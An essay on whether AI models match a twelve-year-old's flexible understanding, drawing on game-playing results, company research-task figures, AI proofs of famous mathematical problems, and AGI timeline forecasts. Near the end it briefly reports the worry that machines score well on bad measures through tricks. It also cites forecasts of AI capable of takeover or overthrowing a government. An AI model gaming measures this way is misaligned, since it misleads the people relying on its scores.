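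The saxophone analogy is also too pessimistic about models. We can't write down how to play the saxophone because so much of the skill is physical, but a model can save many of its skills as programs and run them again later. In October 2026, four agents running Google's Gemini 4 Argon finished Minecraft by killing its final monster, the Ender Dragon. Hawking (2026) reports in *Four AI Agents Have Slain Minecraft's Ender Dragon* that this took just over a day and about $520, and that the agents wrote 2,783 programs along the way. This is impressive, but Minecraft is at least as well documented as Pokémon, so the result is weak evidence that models can learn an unfamiliar game.

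A sequel, Slay the Spire 2, would be a better test, because there is less about it online to memorise. In January Cotra gave a 20% chance that by the end of 2026 an AI would win as often as a top player with 50 hours of practice, given similar practice and no special training. By 13 August this hadn't happened. The best attempt she found used a harness built for the game and won 6 of 10 runs at the lowest difficulty, but none of 21 runs two levels higher. She noted that the AI had probably practised less than the human, but doubted that more practice would have brought it up to a top player's level.

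A top player is a much higher standard than a twelve-year-old, but the game could also help settle whether notes are a good replacement for continual learning. Each run starts from the beginning, so researchers could plot a model's win rate against the number of runs played and do the same for children. If notes are a good replacement, the two curves should have a similar shape. If the model improves for five runs and then stops while the children keep improving, Patel is probably right.

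### Weddings and research jobs

Cotra's forecasts also included two party-planning jobs. The easier one was a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, with invitations, food, a cake and decorations. In August she called the result unclear because models seemed able to do every part, but she knew of no documented case of one doing the whole job. The harder one was a wedding for 100 guests, which would mean finding a venue, negotiating with caterers and photographers, and updating a seating plan as people replied. She thought AI was still far from managing this, and expected poor reliability and judgement to be the main problems.

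No twelve-year-old could organise a wedding either, so this failure shows only that AI falls short of a competent adult. Most paid work is also beyond a twelve-year-old, but jobs provide evidence about learning over weeks and months, which games mostly can't.

Some of the best figures come from AI companies themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The mix of tasks changed over those months, so some of the rise may have come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over.

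Agents succeeded 79% of the time when they were monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time when they were writing the code that serves models to users. A lack of continual learning would explain this gap well. Somebody watching a training run looks at similar charts every day, and trouble usually shows up in the numbers. Code that serves millions of users is part of a huge system with its own history, and an engineer may need months to learn which parts break when changed. But the code may also be harder to write, since it has to be both correct and extremely fast, and we can't tell from OpenAI's percentages which explanation is right.

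Technology writer Ramez Naam found a similar gap between tests and office work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that agents complete 80% of the time inside two companies with the length predicted from benchmark scores. The predictions were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. A test has to include whatever a stranger needs to complete it, whereas office work often depends on things colleagues know but haven't written down. We would expect this kind of gap if Patel is right. But real tasks also tend to have vaguer goals than test questions and no program to mark the answers, so a model with perfect memory might still do worse on them.

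We could distinguish these explanations by giving an agent and a newly hired engineer the same part of OpenAI's serving code to work on for six months. The engineer would probably also struggle in the first week. If the agent kept good notes and improved as fast as the engineer, its fixed weights would matter much less than Patel thinks. If the agent was still failing three tasks in four after six months, while the engineer had become reliable, neither a lack of knowledge nor the difficulty of the code would adequately explain its failures.

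## Discoveries in mathematics as evidence of understanding

The strongest evidence against the claim comes from mathematics, where a model can do original work without knowing how an office works. Most of this evidence is less than a year old. In 2025, mathematics still seemed to support the critics. In his debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Abram Demski described using a language model as an interactive textbook on category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics about how structures relate. He double-checked all its explanations and found no flaws, but when he asked it to apply the same ideas in a slightly new way, it made basic mistakes.

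Demski compared such models to students who have memorised the textbook but never done the exercises. He thought they might be answering too quickly, because knowledgeable people seem to answer quickly. He also considered a more serious explanation, that they can handle questions close to the textbook's but can't extend the ideas to new cases. He hadn't tried these conversations with a reasoning model, so even in 2025 his example described an older kind of system.

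### What the models have proved

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. Another settled the Navier–Stokes problem in September, and in October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050 (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

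AI systems solved two more famous problems within a fortnight. On 2 December Anthropic published Claude's solution to the invariant subspace problem. Two days later OpenAI published its model's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The model constructed an "exotic" sphere. We can match its points with those of an ordinary four-dimensional sphere so that neighbours stay neighbours, but every such matching has a crease somewhere.

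All three results have proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. (For the exotic spheres, the Lean proof covers one example, while the papers argue that there are infinitely many, as GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains.)

### A rule that leaves nothing in place

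The invariant subspace problem is the easiest of the three to examine closely, because Claude's paper is only five pages long. The problem concerns linear transformations, which keep straight lines straight and leave the centre where it is. An invariant subspace is a line, plane or larger flat space through the centre that a transformation maps into itself. For example, when a globe spins, nearly every point on it moves but the axis stays in place, so the axis is an invariant subspace.

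If we allow complex numbers, every linear transformation in a finite number of dimensions above one has a nontrivial invariant subspace. For example, a quarter turn of a sheet of paper, which sends (x, y) to (−y, x), moves every real line through the origin but keeps the complex line through (1, −i) in place. It sends (1, −i) to (i, 1), which is i times (1, −i).

The problem asks whether this is still true in infinitely many dimensions. A point is then an infinite list of numbers whose squared sizes add up to a finite total. A transformation is a rule that turns each list into another without stretching any list by more than a fixed factor. For example, one rule puts a zero in front of each list, so that (a, b, c, …) becomes (0, a, b, …). This rule leaves no line in place, but it turns every list that starts with zero into another list that starts with zero, so those lists form an invariant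 subspace.

Claude built a rule that has none except the two trivial ones that every rule has (the list of zeros alone, and the whole space). If you take any list that isn't all zeros, apply Claude's rule to it over and over, and mix the results in the right proportions, you can get as close as you like to any other list.

Experts had been trying to prove the opposite. According to *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), a post on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof in 2013 that every such rule has an invariant subspace, but withdrew it after a gap was found. In 2023 Per Enflo, who had found rules without invariant subspaces in a more general kind of space, published another argument that none exist in the ordinary kind.

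According to the blog, Claude's rule is the limit of a series of simpler rules, each based on a larger finite block of numbers than the last. Within its block, each simpler rule eventually turns everything to zero, much as (1, 2, 3) might become (0, 1, 2), then (0, 0, 1), then (0, 0, 0). Each simpler rule also maps its block into itself, so it has an invariant subspace. The hard part is making all of these subspaces disappear in the limit.

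Claude drew on earlier work. On 5 November, while working on the problem, it read a construction from one of OpenAI's October results, which had solved an easier version. OpenAI's construction also used blocks, but kept them separate, so the rule maps each block into itself. That makes each block an invariant subspace, which the harder problem doesn't allow. Claude instead linked copies of a single block with small disturbances, so that none of them stayed separate. It had a proof by 14 November, and Anthropic's researchers then checked the argument and helped improve the writing.

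Claude took an idea that had worked on one problem and changed the part that would have failed on another, which is very close to what Demski's model couldn't do. Our definition of flexible understanding includes carrying an idea to an unfamiliar case and noticing when a familiar problem has changed. Claude seems to have done both at a level few people could match.

### From a proof to understanding

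The argument that these models understand mathematics goes roughly like this. Experts had failed to solve the problems for decades, so the solutions weren't in the training text. The models must therefore have worked them out rather than recalled them, and nobody can work out such solutions without understanding the subject deeply.

The point about recall is hard to dispute. On the invariant subspace problem, a model that repeated what it had read would probably have tended toward the wrong answer, since the two best-known recent attempts were both arguments for that answer. But a model can still remember all the pieces of a proof, and the argument holds only if putting them together requires understanding.

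It would also be an exaggeration to say that no person could have proved these things. Alpöge worked on the Riemann hypothesis alongside Claude, although he wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Williams reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a 900-page draft proof, written without AI, with other mathematicians months before. They are still working through it, but if it is correct, a person has proved the Riemann hypothesis too.

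A sceptic might say that the models simply search faster than we do, and the best example is the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old statement about polynomials that Claude Fable 5 disproved in July. The counterexample is a list of polynomials that any mathematician can check by hand, and The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* compares finding it to finding a needle in a haystack. In August, the essay *Counterexample Machines* argued that models were unusually well suited to searching for counterexamples, where a computer can reject a bad guess in seconds, and much less suited to proofs that must cover infinitely many cases.

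But a blind search would have been hopeless. Three polynomials in three variables, with no term above the fifth degree, have 168 coefficients. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10^80 combinations, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. The model must have had a good way of choosing where to look. Bartosz Naskręcki, a mathematician quoted by The Next Web, said that such a search takes real insight. And the Riemann hypothesis is a statement about infinitely many cases, so the distinction the essay drew held for about three months.

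### New combinations or new concepts?

Mathematicians who have read the proofs mostly describe them as new combinations of known ideas. The clearest account concerns a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had been able to prove until an OpenAI model did so in October. Both versions are about how accurately we can estimate the number of primes up to a given size x. There are about 38 billion primes below a trillion. If the Riemann hypothesis holds, the standard estimate is wrong by at most about a million, the square root of a trillion. The weaker "quasi-Riemann" version requires only that the error grow no faster than some power of x with an exponent less than 1.

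Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof did not need the new concepts mathematicians had long expected it to require. Alexander Dunn, a number theorist who has been working to understand the proof, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Some of those ideas came from Dunn and from Maksym Radziwiłł, who is also studying the proof.

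The exotic spheres have a similar history. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, writes that one of OpenAI's two proofs follows a programme that Morrison helped develop before leaving research mathematics. That proof uses "lasagna modules", which Morrison and two colleagues invented to tell four-dimensional spaces apart. Only the other proof, which uses different tools, has a Lean version.

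These proofs deserve no less credit for using old techniques, just as a teacher wouldn't call it shallow if a schoolchild found a surprising connection between two lessons. Dunn and Radziwiłł knew their own techniques better than anybody, but hadn't seen that those techniques could lead to this result. Tao said in March that the Riemann hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between two areas that nobody had linked, so he evidently considered the two kinds of discovery comparable.

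We can't yet say whether the full Riemann proof contains a beautiful new idea or an enormous number of small steps. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, and the written version takes up more than 250,000 pages, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

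Nobody seems to have identified a new concept in these results that mathematicians now want to use elsewhere. The Algorithmic Bridge reports that OpenAI's Noam Brown, who has an incentive to promote the company's models, said after one of its announcements that its Astra model "isn't building new branches of mathematics". So Benson-Tilsen's prediction that models wouldn't produce many interesting concepts has held up so far, but his prediction that they wouldn't do insightful science on their own looks much weaker.

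### Proofs that people can't follow

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof is supposed to be something people can share, follow and learn from. A verified file that nobody understands doesn't meet that standard, so in their view mathematicians haven't got what they wanted from the Riemann hypothesis.

This is a reasonable view of what mathematics is for, but it concerns our understanding, not the model's. A model could understand a proof and explain it badly, just as a brilliant chess player can be a hopeless teacher. Still, we ask children to explain their answers because a pupil who can't may have copied them, and some of the AI proofs raise a similar suspicion. In August Alpöge announced a result about the six-dimensional sphere with a paper of nearly 100 pages, written using Claude. Mohammed Abouzaid, a geometer at Stanford,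 told Quanta Magazine that the paper was very "poorly written".

In 2025 Demski's model explained mathematics well but applied it badly, and some 2026 models have nearly the opposite problem. Claude's paper on invariant subspaces is an exception. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that the mathematician Cătălin Badea has already published a step-by-step walkthrough of the argument. Go Check Yourself also ran the Lean proof through three separate checkers.

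### When nobody can mark the answer

A better objection is that mathematics is unusually easy to mark, since the proof checker Lean can grade a million practice proofs without making mistakes. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can check and its performance on open-ended ones. They expect models to keep improving quickly, but think that most measures of progress cover only the tasks a computer can check.

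Kapoor and colleagues therefore asked AI agents to do open-ended research and write papers about it. Expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers. The team calls these first results and plans to repeat the test with newer models. A twelve-year-old couldn't write an acceptable research paper either, so the rejections don't show that the agents are less capable than a child. But they do suggest that we shouldn't use a model's success at proofs to predict how it would do at work without set criteria for grading, which children do a lot of.

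Toby Ord thinks mathematics itself has an open-ended side. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, recorded in July 2026, he called the disproof of Erdős's conjecture impressive because it connected two areas that nobody had known were related. But mathematics has infinitely many true statements, nearly all of them dull, and somebody has to decide which are worth proving. Ord wasn't convinced that AI could do this, and he also said that AI systems can't create new theories.

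His example is Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948. Ralph Hartley had proposed a measure of information in 1928, but it didn't account for random noise or for some messages being likelier than others. Engineers therefore had no precise way to ask how much information a noisy telephone line could carry. Shannon's definition made the question precise, using the same logarithm of a probability that companies now use to measure a language model's errors. One surprising result was that a line that flips 11% of its ones and zeros at random can still carry messages almost perfectly at half its normal speed. A model that was good at proofs could have proved this theorem, but only after somebody had thought of the definition.

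Ord makes a related distinction between two sources of progress in AI research. One is hill climbing, which means making small changes and keeping those that help. The other is rare creative ideas, such as building intelligence out of networks of simple units. He thought current models might manage the hill climbing but hadn't shown that they could have the rare ideas. Claude's linked blocks are hard to classify this way. They are certainly not a new theory like Shannon's, and they changed only one part of an existing construction, but that change solved a problem that experts had been unable to solve for decades.

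### Einstein in 1911

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a test of whether an AI system can have an idea of that size. Researchers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

The date is well chosen. By 1911 Einstein had realised that someone in a closed box can't tell the pull of gravity from steady acceleration. Mathematicians had already worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit was turning by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory could explain. The missing idea was that gravity is the curvature of space and time. An examiner could check whether the resulting theory gives the 43 arcseconds, but nobody could have marked the steps leading to it.

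The test resembles Benson-Tilsen's proposal to remove Cantor's diagonal argument from a model's training, but excluding text after a certain date is simpler than finding everything that depends on one idea. It would still be hard to keep the answer out, because a single later edition with the wrong date could reveal it, and so could a hint in the researchers' questions. Much less text exists from before 1911 than today's models train on, so the system might fail only because it had too little training data.

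If a model discovered general relativity, that would be very strong evidence against the view that models can only rearrange other people's concepts. But failing to discover it would be almost no evidence that a model lacks a twelve-year-old's flexible understanding, since no twelve-year-old would discover it either.

### Better than mathematicians, worse than a child

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the best-known statement of the shallowness claim, saw the Riemann proof as cause for alarm. He compared it to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of enriched uranium. Williams considers that possibility, but also the possibility that the intelligence needed for the proof doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and code. In that case, a model could solve the hardest problems in the world and still struggle to plan a wedding.

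Claude Fable 5, which found the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, also walked past a building in a fan-made Pokémon game and five hours later couldn't recall where the building was. A proof doesn't change while the model works on it, and everything the model needs is on the page. In the game, the model had to decide what was worth remembering without being told when it had decided badly, as a child has to do all day.

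A company could test whether mathematical ability carries over to other tasks by taking two copies of the same pretrained model and training one heavily on proofs and the other equally heavily on something unrelated, such as translation. It would then test both on altered riddles and an unfamiliar game with no guide. If the copy trained on proofs did much better, it would have learned something more general than mathematics, and the Riemann proof would be good evidence that models are gaining a child's flexible understanding. If it did no better, the proof would still be impressive, but we could doubt that the model that produced it could handle a situation as unfamiliar as a first week at school.

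The open-ended side needs a test that a child can pass. Suppose some children have a wall, three tennis balls and a friend with one arm in a sling. A twelve-year-old can usually invent a game for them, notice after ten minutes that it's too easy, and change the rules. A model could try the same task, working from a description and the children's complaints. The children would then choose which games to keep playing, without knowing who invented them. If they picked the model's games as often as another child's, it would be much harder to argue that AI needs a computer to check its work.

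## Forecasts of when the gap will close

Hardly anyone has tried to predict when an AI system will match a child's flexible understanding. Most forecasters instead predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, and they define it differently. Some mean a system that can do any mental task an ordinary person can, some mean one that matches the best experts, and others mean one that could take over most office jobs. Two forecasters who name the same year may therefore expect quite different systems.

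A system that could do everything an ordinary adult's mind can do would have to learn as flexibly as a child, so the gap would close by the time such a system exists. We can't infer a latest date for closing the gap from a forecast of when AI will do most office work or most AI research, because a system might do that work thanks to an enormous amount of practice and still be slower than a child at picking up an unfamiliar game.

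Ilya Sutskever's forecast is the closest to our question. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he predicted a system that can learn as well as a person in five to twenty years, between 2030 and 2045. In summer 2025, Patel had given even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. Patel has since changed his mind about how soon powerful AI will arrive.

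### Before 2030

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has a definition of "minimal AGI" that covers the gap well. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes it as an artificial agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do. To qualify, an agent has to pass a full set of such tasks, and then teams of people with access to every detail of the system have to search for a weak point for months and find none. In late November 2026, according to Digg, Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of minimal AGI before 2028. If he is right, the gap will probably close within about thirteen months of that forecast.

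Demis Hassabis, who runs the same company, now expects AGI within two to three years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon'*). Earlier in 2026 he said three to five. By AGI he means a system with the full range of human mental abilities, a higher standard than Legg's, so if he is right, the gap will close by late 2029. Both men have a commercial reason to sound optimistic, but they also see models that the public doesn't.

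In his 2025 debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Abram Demski put the chance of a general intelligence that could rapidly improve itself without limit at about 50% by 2029, or 60% by 2030. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which AI companies automate their own research, persuaded him that models don't have to improve steadily at everything. If they get good enough at AI research, their other abilities can catch up later. His forecast therefore allows the gap to stay open until quite late and then close quickly.

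Kokotajlo holds the same view with more confidence. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he says AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects models' need for so much data to "melt away" soon afterwards, leaving systems that learn quickly from all sorts of experience.

### Wide ranges

Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote the best-known statement of the claim, don't say when AI's understanding will stop being shallow. In *The Problem* (2025), researchers at MIRI, the institute where the two work, write that they would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. They also doubt that AI will stay at human level for long. In Go, programs went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing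 one against the best. If general learning follows the same pattern, AI could pass twelve-year-olds and professors at almost the same time.

Toby Ord thinks nearly everybody should give a wide range of dates instead of a single year, because well-informed people disagree so much. In early 2026, he made a forecast for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that doubles the speed of scientific and technological progress. His range for its arrival was 3 to 100 years, with a 10% chance of an earlier date and a 10% chance of a later one. His middle estimate was 2038. Such a system might well have a child's flexibility, but his definition doesn't require it.

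Ord also pointed out that Kokotajlo's range was wider than his reputation suggests. At the time, Kokotajlo gave AI an even chance of matching top experts at virtually every mental task by 2030, and a 10% chance of taking until after 2050.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo in Patel's November 2026 interview. Erdil gives a 10% to 20% chance that AI will set off an explosion of progress in AI research within three years, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's middle estimate for the full automation of work is 2040. He previously estimated 2045 for remote work alone, so his forecast has also moved earlier.

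### Waiting for new ideas

Benson-Tilsen gave less than a 4% chance that present research programmes would reach AGI by 2030. His forecast is more relevant to the comparison with children than most AGI forecasts, because he defines AGI as a system that can form ideas for itself, as a toddler forms the idea of a chair. Every healthy twelve-year-old meets that standard, so his forecast is close to a prediction that the gap will still be open in 2030.

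In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel that AGI was "still a decade away". He meant AI that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person, though he mostly had office work in mind. One of his main reasons was that models lack continual learning. He called the remaining problems tractable but difficult.

Yann LeCun, who left Meta to start his own company, has argued for years that language models are the wrong route to human-level AI. He thinks researchers need systems that learn how the physical world behaves. He often points out that a ten-year-old can clear the dinner table and load the dishwasher without practice. Robots are a slightly unfair test of understanding, because a machine could understand a chore and still lack the dexterity to do it. Still, Erdil expects AI to control robots that fold laundry at about human speed in 2027.

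In late 2024 Gary Marcus bet Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on policy, that by the end of 2027 AI would be able to do fewer than eight of ten tasks they had drawn up together. One task is to learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it. Another is to convert written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check, which AI systems can now do on a huge scale. But the list also includes writing books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, so Marcus could win the bet even if AI had caught up with every twelve-year-old.

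These people may disagree with Legg and Hassabis less than they seem to, because they made their forecasts at different times. Karpathy and Sutskever gave their dates about a year ago, before AI solved any of the famous mathematical problems of 2026. We can't tell how much they would all still disagree if everyone answered the same question today.

### How Patel changed his mind

In a June 2025 essay about learning on the job (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), Patel wrote that using AI had made him expect AGI later. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts and pick out clips, and rated their work five out of ten. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he wondered why people who expected AGI soon were so enthusiastic about training models on checkable tasks. He argued that if a human-like learner were nearly here, nobody would need to teach models to use Excel first.

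By November 2026, Patel's forecast had shortened considerably. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. He now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. He hasn't concluded that models have started to learn as people do. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he remarks that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. His forecast changed because he now thinks AI could speed up AI research without learning as people do.

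*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that many others revised their forecasts in the same few weeks. They were reacting to a report by METR, whose staff had spent three months inside Anthropic studying how much AI speeds up its research. Because they were responding to the same report, their revisions are weaker evidence than if each person had reached the conclusion separately. Demski admits that his forecasts depend heavily on whom he has talked to most recently. After talking to Benson-Tilsen he expects superintelligence to take decades, and after talking to Kokotajlo he expects it within ten years.

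Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who has stayed more sceptical, thinks the competitive culture around San Francisco amplifies any worry about AI. In *Where I stand on RSI* (Lambert, 2026), he recalls that the main dangers people warned about in 2023 and 2024 didn't arrive when predicted.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts, including his own, with what had happened by October 2026. His forecasts were bolder than most but usually still underestimated how fast AI would progress.

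| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| When will AI solve an open problem on the level of a Millennium Prize problem? | About 2054 (middle answer of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard maths test, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
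| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Passed in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, did worst, along with the general public. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who foresaw the progress in mathematics, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Todd reports that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*, which many readers found absurdly fast.

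Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that what they promised within six months usually took six to eighteen months. If this pattern held over longer periods, Hassabis's forecast of two to three years would become two to nine years, and AGI would arrive between 2028 and 2035. But nobody has tested the pattern over periods that long.

Apart from revenue, everything in the table is easy for a computer or an expert to mark. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Forecasters underestimated AI's progress on tests and proofs but not its effect on the economy, where unclear goals and unwritten knowledge matter more. We don't know whether progress on closing the gap will outpace forecasts, as it did on tests and proofs, or match them, as AI's economic effect has.

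Ajeya Cotra's forecasts show a similar split. In January 2026 she chose five tasks she thought AI had an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and five harder ones she gave a 20% chance. If she was well calibrated, about five of the ten should come true. By 13 August, according to Planned Obsolescence, AI had beaten a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and could probably write a simple two-hour story game. She also gave AI credit "in spirit" for a paper in a top mathematics journal, because it could do the mathematics but might explain the work too badly to publish. That brings the count to four of the ten, with more than four months left.

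She concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Mathematics was far ahead, games were a bit ahead, and party planning and video were roughly on schedule. She warned that she had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. So the 30% to 50% figure is probably too high for the sort of learning a child does at a new school.

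Cole Wyeth, the sceptic who had said that AI completing long software tasks would change his mind, lost a bet with Kokotajlo. In 2025 Wyeth suspected that much of the recent progress was illusory, and expected METR's measurements to show this before AI could handle eight-hour tasks. He conceded when the score for Claude Opus 4.6 came out. He now thinks AGI will probably come very soon, though he sees some chance that it will take much longer. But software is one of the skills companies train hardest, so the result is weak evidence about how well AI handles unfamiliar situations.

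### Mistakes a five-year-old wouldn't make

Taylor Gordon Lunt's *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) contains one of the few forecasts that mention a child. Lunt predicted that language models would still be "very stupid" at the end of 2027 and make basic mistakes that a five-year-old would never make. In January 2026, Lunt reported that they still made farcical mistakes about once a day. When Lunt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to make a new icon match an old one, it suggested changing the old one.

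The prediction about mistakes will probably come true, because it sets no limit on how rare they can be. If people ask AI a billion questions a day and one answer in a million contains such a mistake, there will be a thousand mistakes every day. Even the best models got some of Kelly's elementary questions wrong. A better prediction would be that models will make such mistakes more often than a five-year-old does on the same questions.

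Some of Lunt's other predictions already look wrong. Lunt thought that AI wouldn't produce important scientific breakthroughs except by accident, but the mathematical discoveries count against this. Lunt also expected broad agreement that language models had reached a plateau, but most of this autumn's forecasters don't believe they have.

However, Lunt also predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would beat a wide variety of video games it hadn't played before. Erdil expects AI in 2027 to beat any game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games. A sceptic and a moderate agree, then, that one of the clearest demonstrations of the gap may soon disappear. But neither says how many hours the AI may take, and a child's advantage has been that they learn quickly.

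### Can we extend the trend?

Demski began the 2025 debate by extrapolating from past progress. GPT-1 wrote roughly like a primary school pupil in 2018, GPT-2 like a middle school pupil in February 2019, and GPT-3 like a high school pupil in 2020. GPT-4 reached the level of an undergraduate in 2023, and Claude 3 Opus that of a graduate student in 2024. If this continued, AI would soon pass the best people in every field. On this scale, AI overtook twelve-year-olds with GPT-2. But GPT-2 could hardly write a consistent story, so the scale can't be measuring flexible understanding.

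Benson-Tilsen objected that people wrote nearly all the training text, so progress could easily stop somewhere in the human range. Demski accepted that this refuted his argument as stated and relied instead on companies' record of finding new methods.

Benson-Tilsen then asked what justifies the prediction. AI's success at more and more tasks doesn't show that it will succeed at truly new ones, unless the tasks it masters have also been getting newer. They did get newer in 2026, when models solved open problems in mathematics and learned ARC Prize's games without instructions. The trend is therefore better evidence for the prediction than it was in 2025, though we still don't know how much the models had practised.

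Even a good trend can give very different dates. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, looked at METR's measure of task length. It had doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024, and every 135 days in 2025 up to August. Suppose a model can do one-hour tasks and we want to know when its successors will do tasks that take a person a month, or about 167 working hours. That takes log₂(167), or about 7.4, doublings:

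```
At 210 days per doubling:  7.4 × 210 = 1,554 days, or 4.3 years
At 135 days per doubling:  7.4 × 135 =   999 days, or 2.7 years
```

In early 2025 nobody could be sure which rate to use. Todd chose one in between, which proved too slow because the faster rate continued. But some people had seen good arguments for a jump to eight-hour tasks by August 2025, and Greenblatt noted that this hadn't happened.

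Nobody has made a chart like METR's for flexible understanding. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose too quickly in 2026 for anyone to extend the trend, and they have little room left to rise. The evidence on learning over several days comes from a few games and some companies' figures about their own staff's work.

### What happens when computing stops growing so fast?

Much of AI's progress has come from computing power, and the amount used in the largest training runs has grown roughly fourfold a year. Dwarkesh Podcast's June 2025 essay argues that this growth can't last much beyond 2030, because companies would run short of chips, electricity and money.

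A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion in 2026 and the price of computing falls by 30% a year. If each year's run uses four times as much computing as the last, its cost is multiplied by 4 × 0.7, or 2.8, every year. A run would then cost about $61 billion in 2030 and about $480 billion in 2032, which is more than the yearly output of most countries.

If closing the gap takes larger models, the chance of closing it in any given year should therefore be highest before about 2030 and lower afterwards. Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 had this shape, implying a 28% chance that AI would equal top experts during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next, and 13% during the one after that. If such AI has not arrived by the end of the current term, the chance for the next is 35 ÷ 72, or about 49%. If it has not arrived by the end of that term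 either, the chance for the following one is 13 ÷ 37, or about 35%.

A slowdown in the growth of computing power would matter less if closing the gap depends on a new idea about learning. Researchers could test many such ideas on small networks, as the BabyLM contest does, and an idea that let models learn from less data would reduce the need for huge training runs. Benson-Tilsen doubts that more computing power would be enough, so his long timelines don't depend on a shortage of it.

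### Can AI automate AI research first?

Most of the very early dates depend on AI doing AI research while it still lacks a child's flexibility. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gives a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. If AI first had to learn as well as a person, such dates would be much harder to defend.

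Demski made a version of this argument in 2025. When Mateusz compared fixing AI's weaknesses to whack-a-mole, Demski replied that models with basic limitations might still become good enough to fix their own remaining weaknesses faster than people could.

Patel thinks AI research suits such a model because researchers can measure their progress. A lower pretraining loss is an improvement whether a person or an AI found it. In his reply to critics, Patel suggests other measures that don't depend on any particular method, including how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. He also argues that good ideas tend to be useful beyond the problem that inspired them. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, and they first tested reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programs.

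Cindy Wu, one of those critics, objected that somebody has to define a measure before a machine can improve on it. Machines can score well on a bad measure by using tricks, and she thinks that turning vague ideas into good measures is most of the work of building AGI. ARC-AGI supports her to some extent, since ARC Prize has had to keep making new versions of the test.

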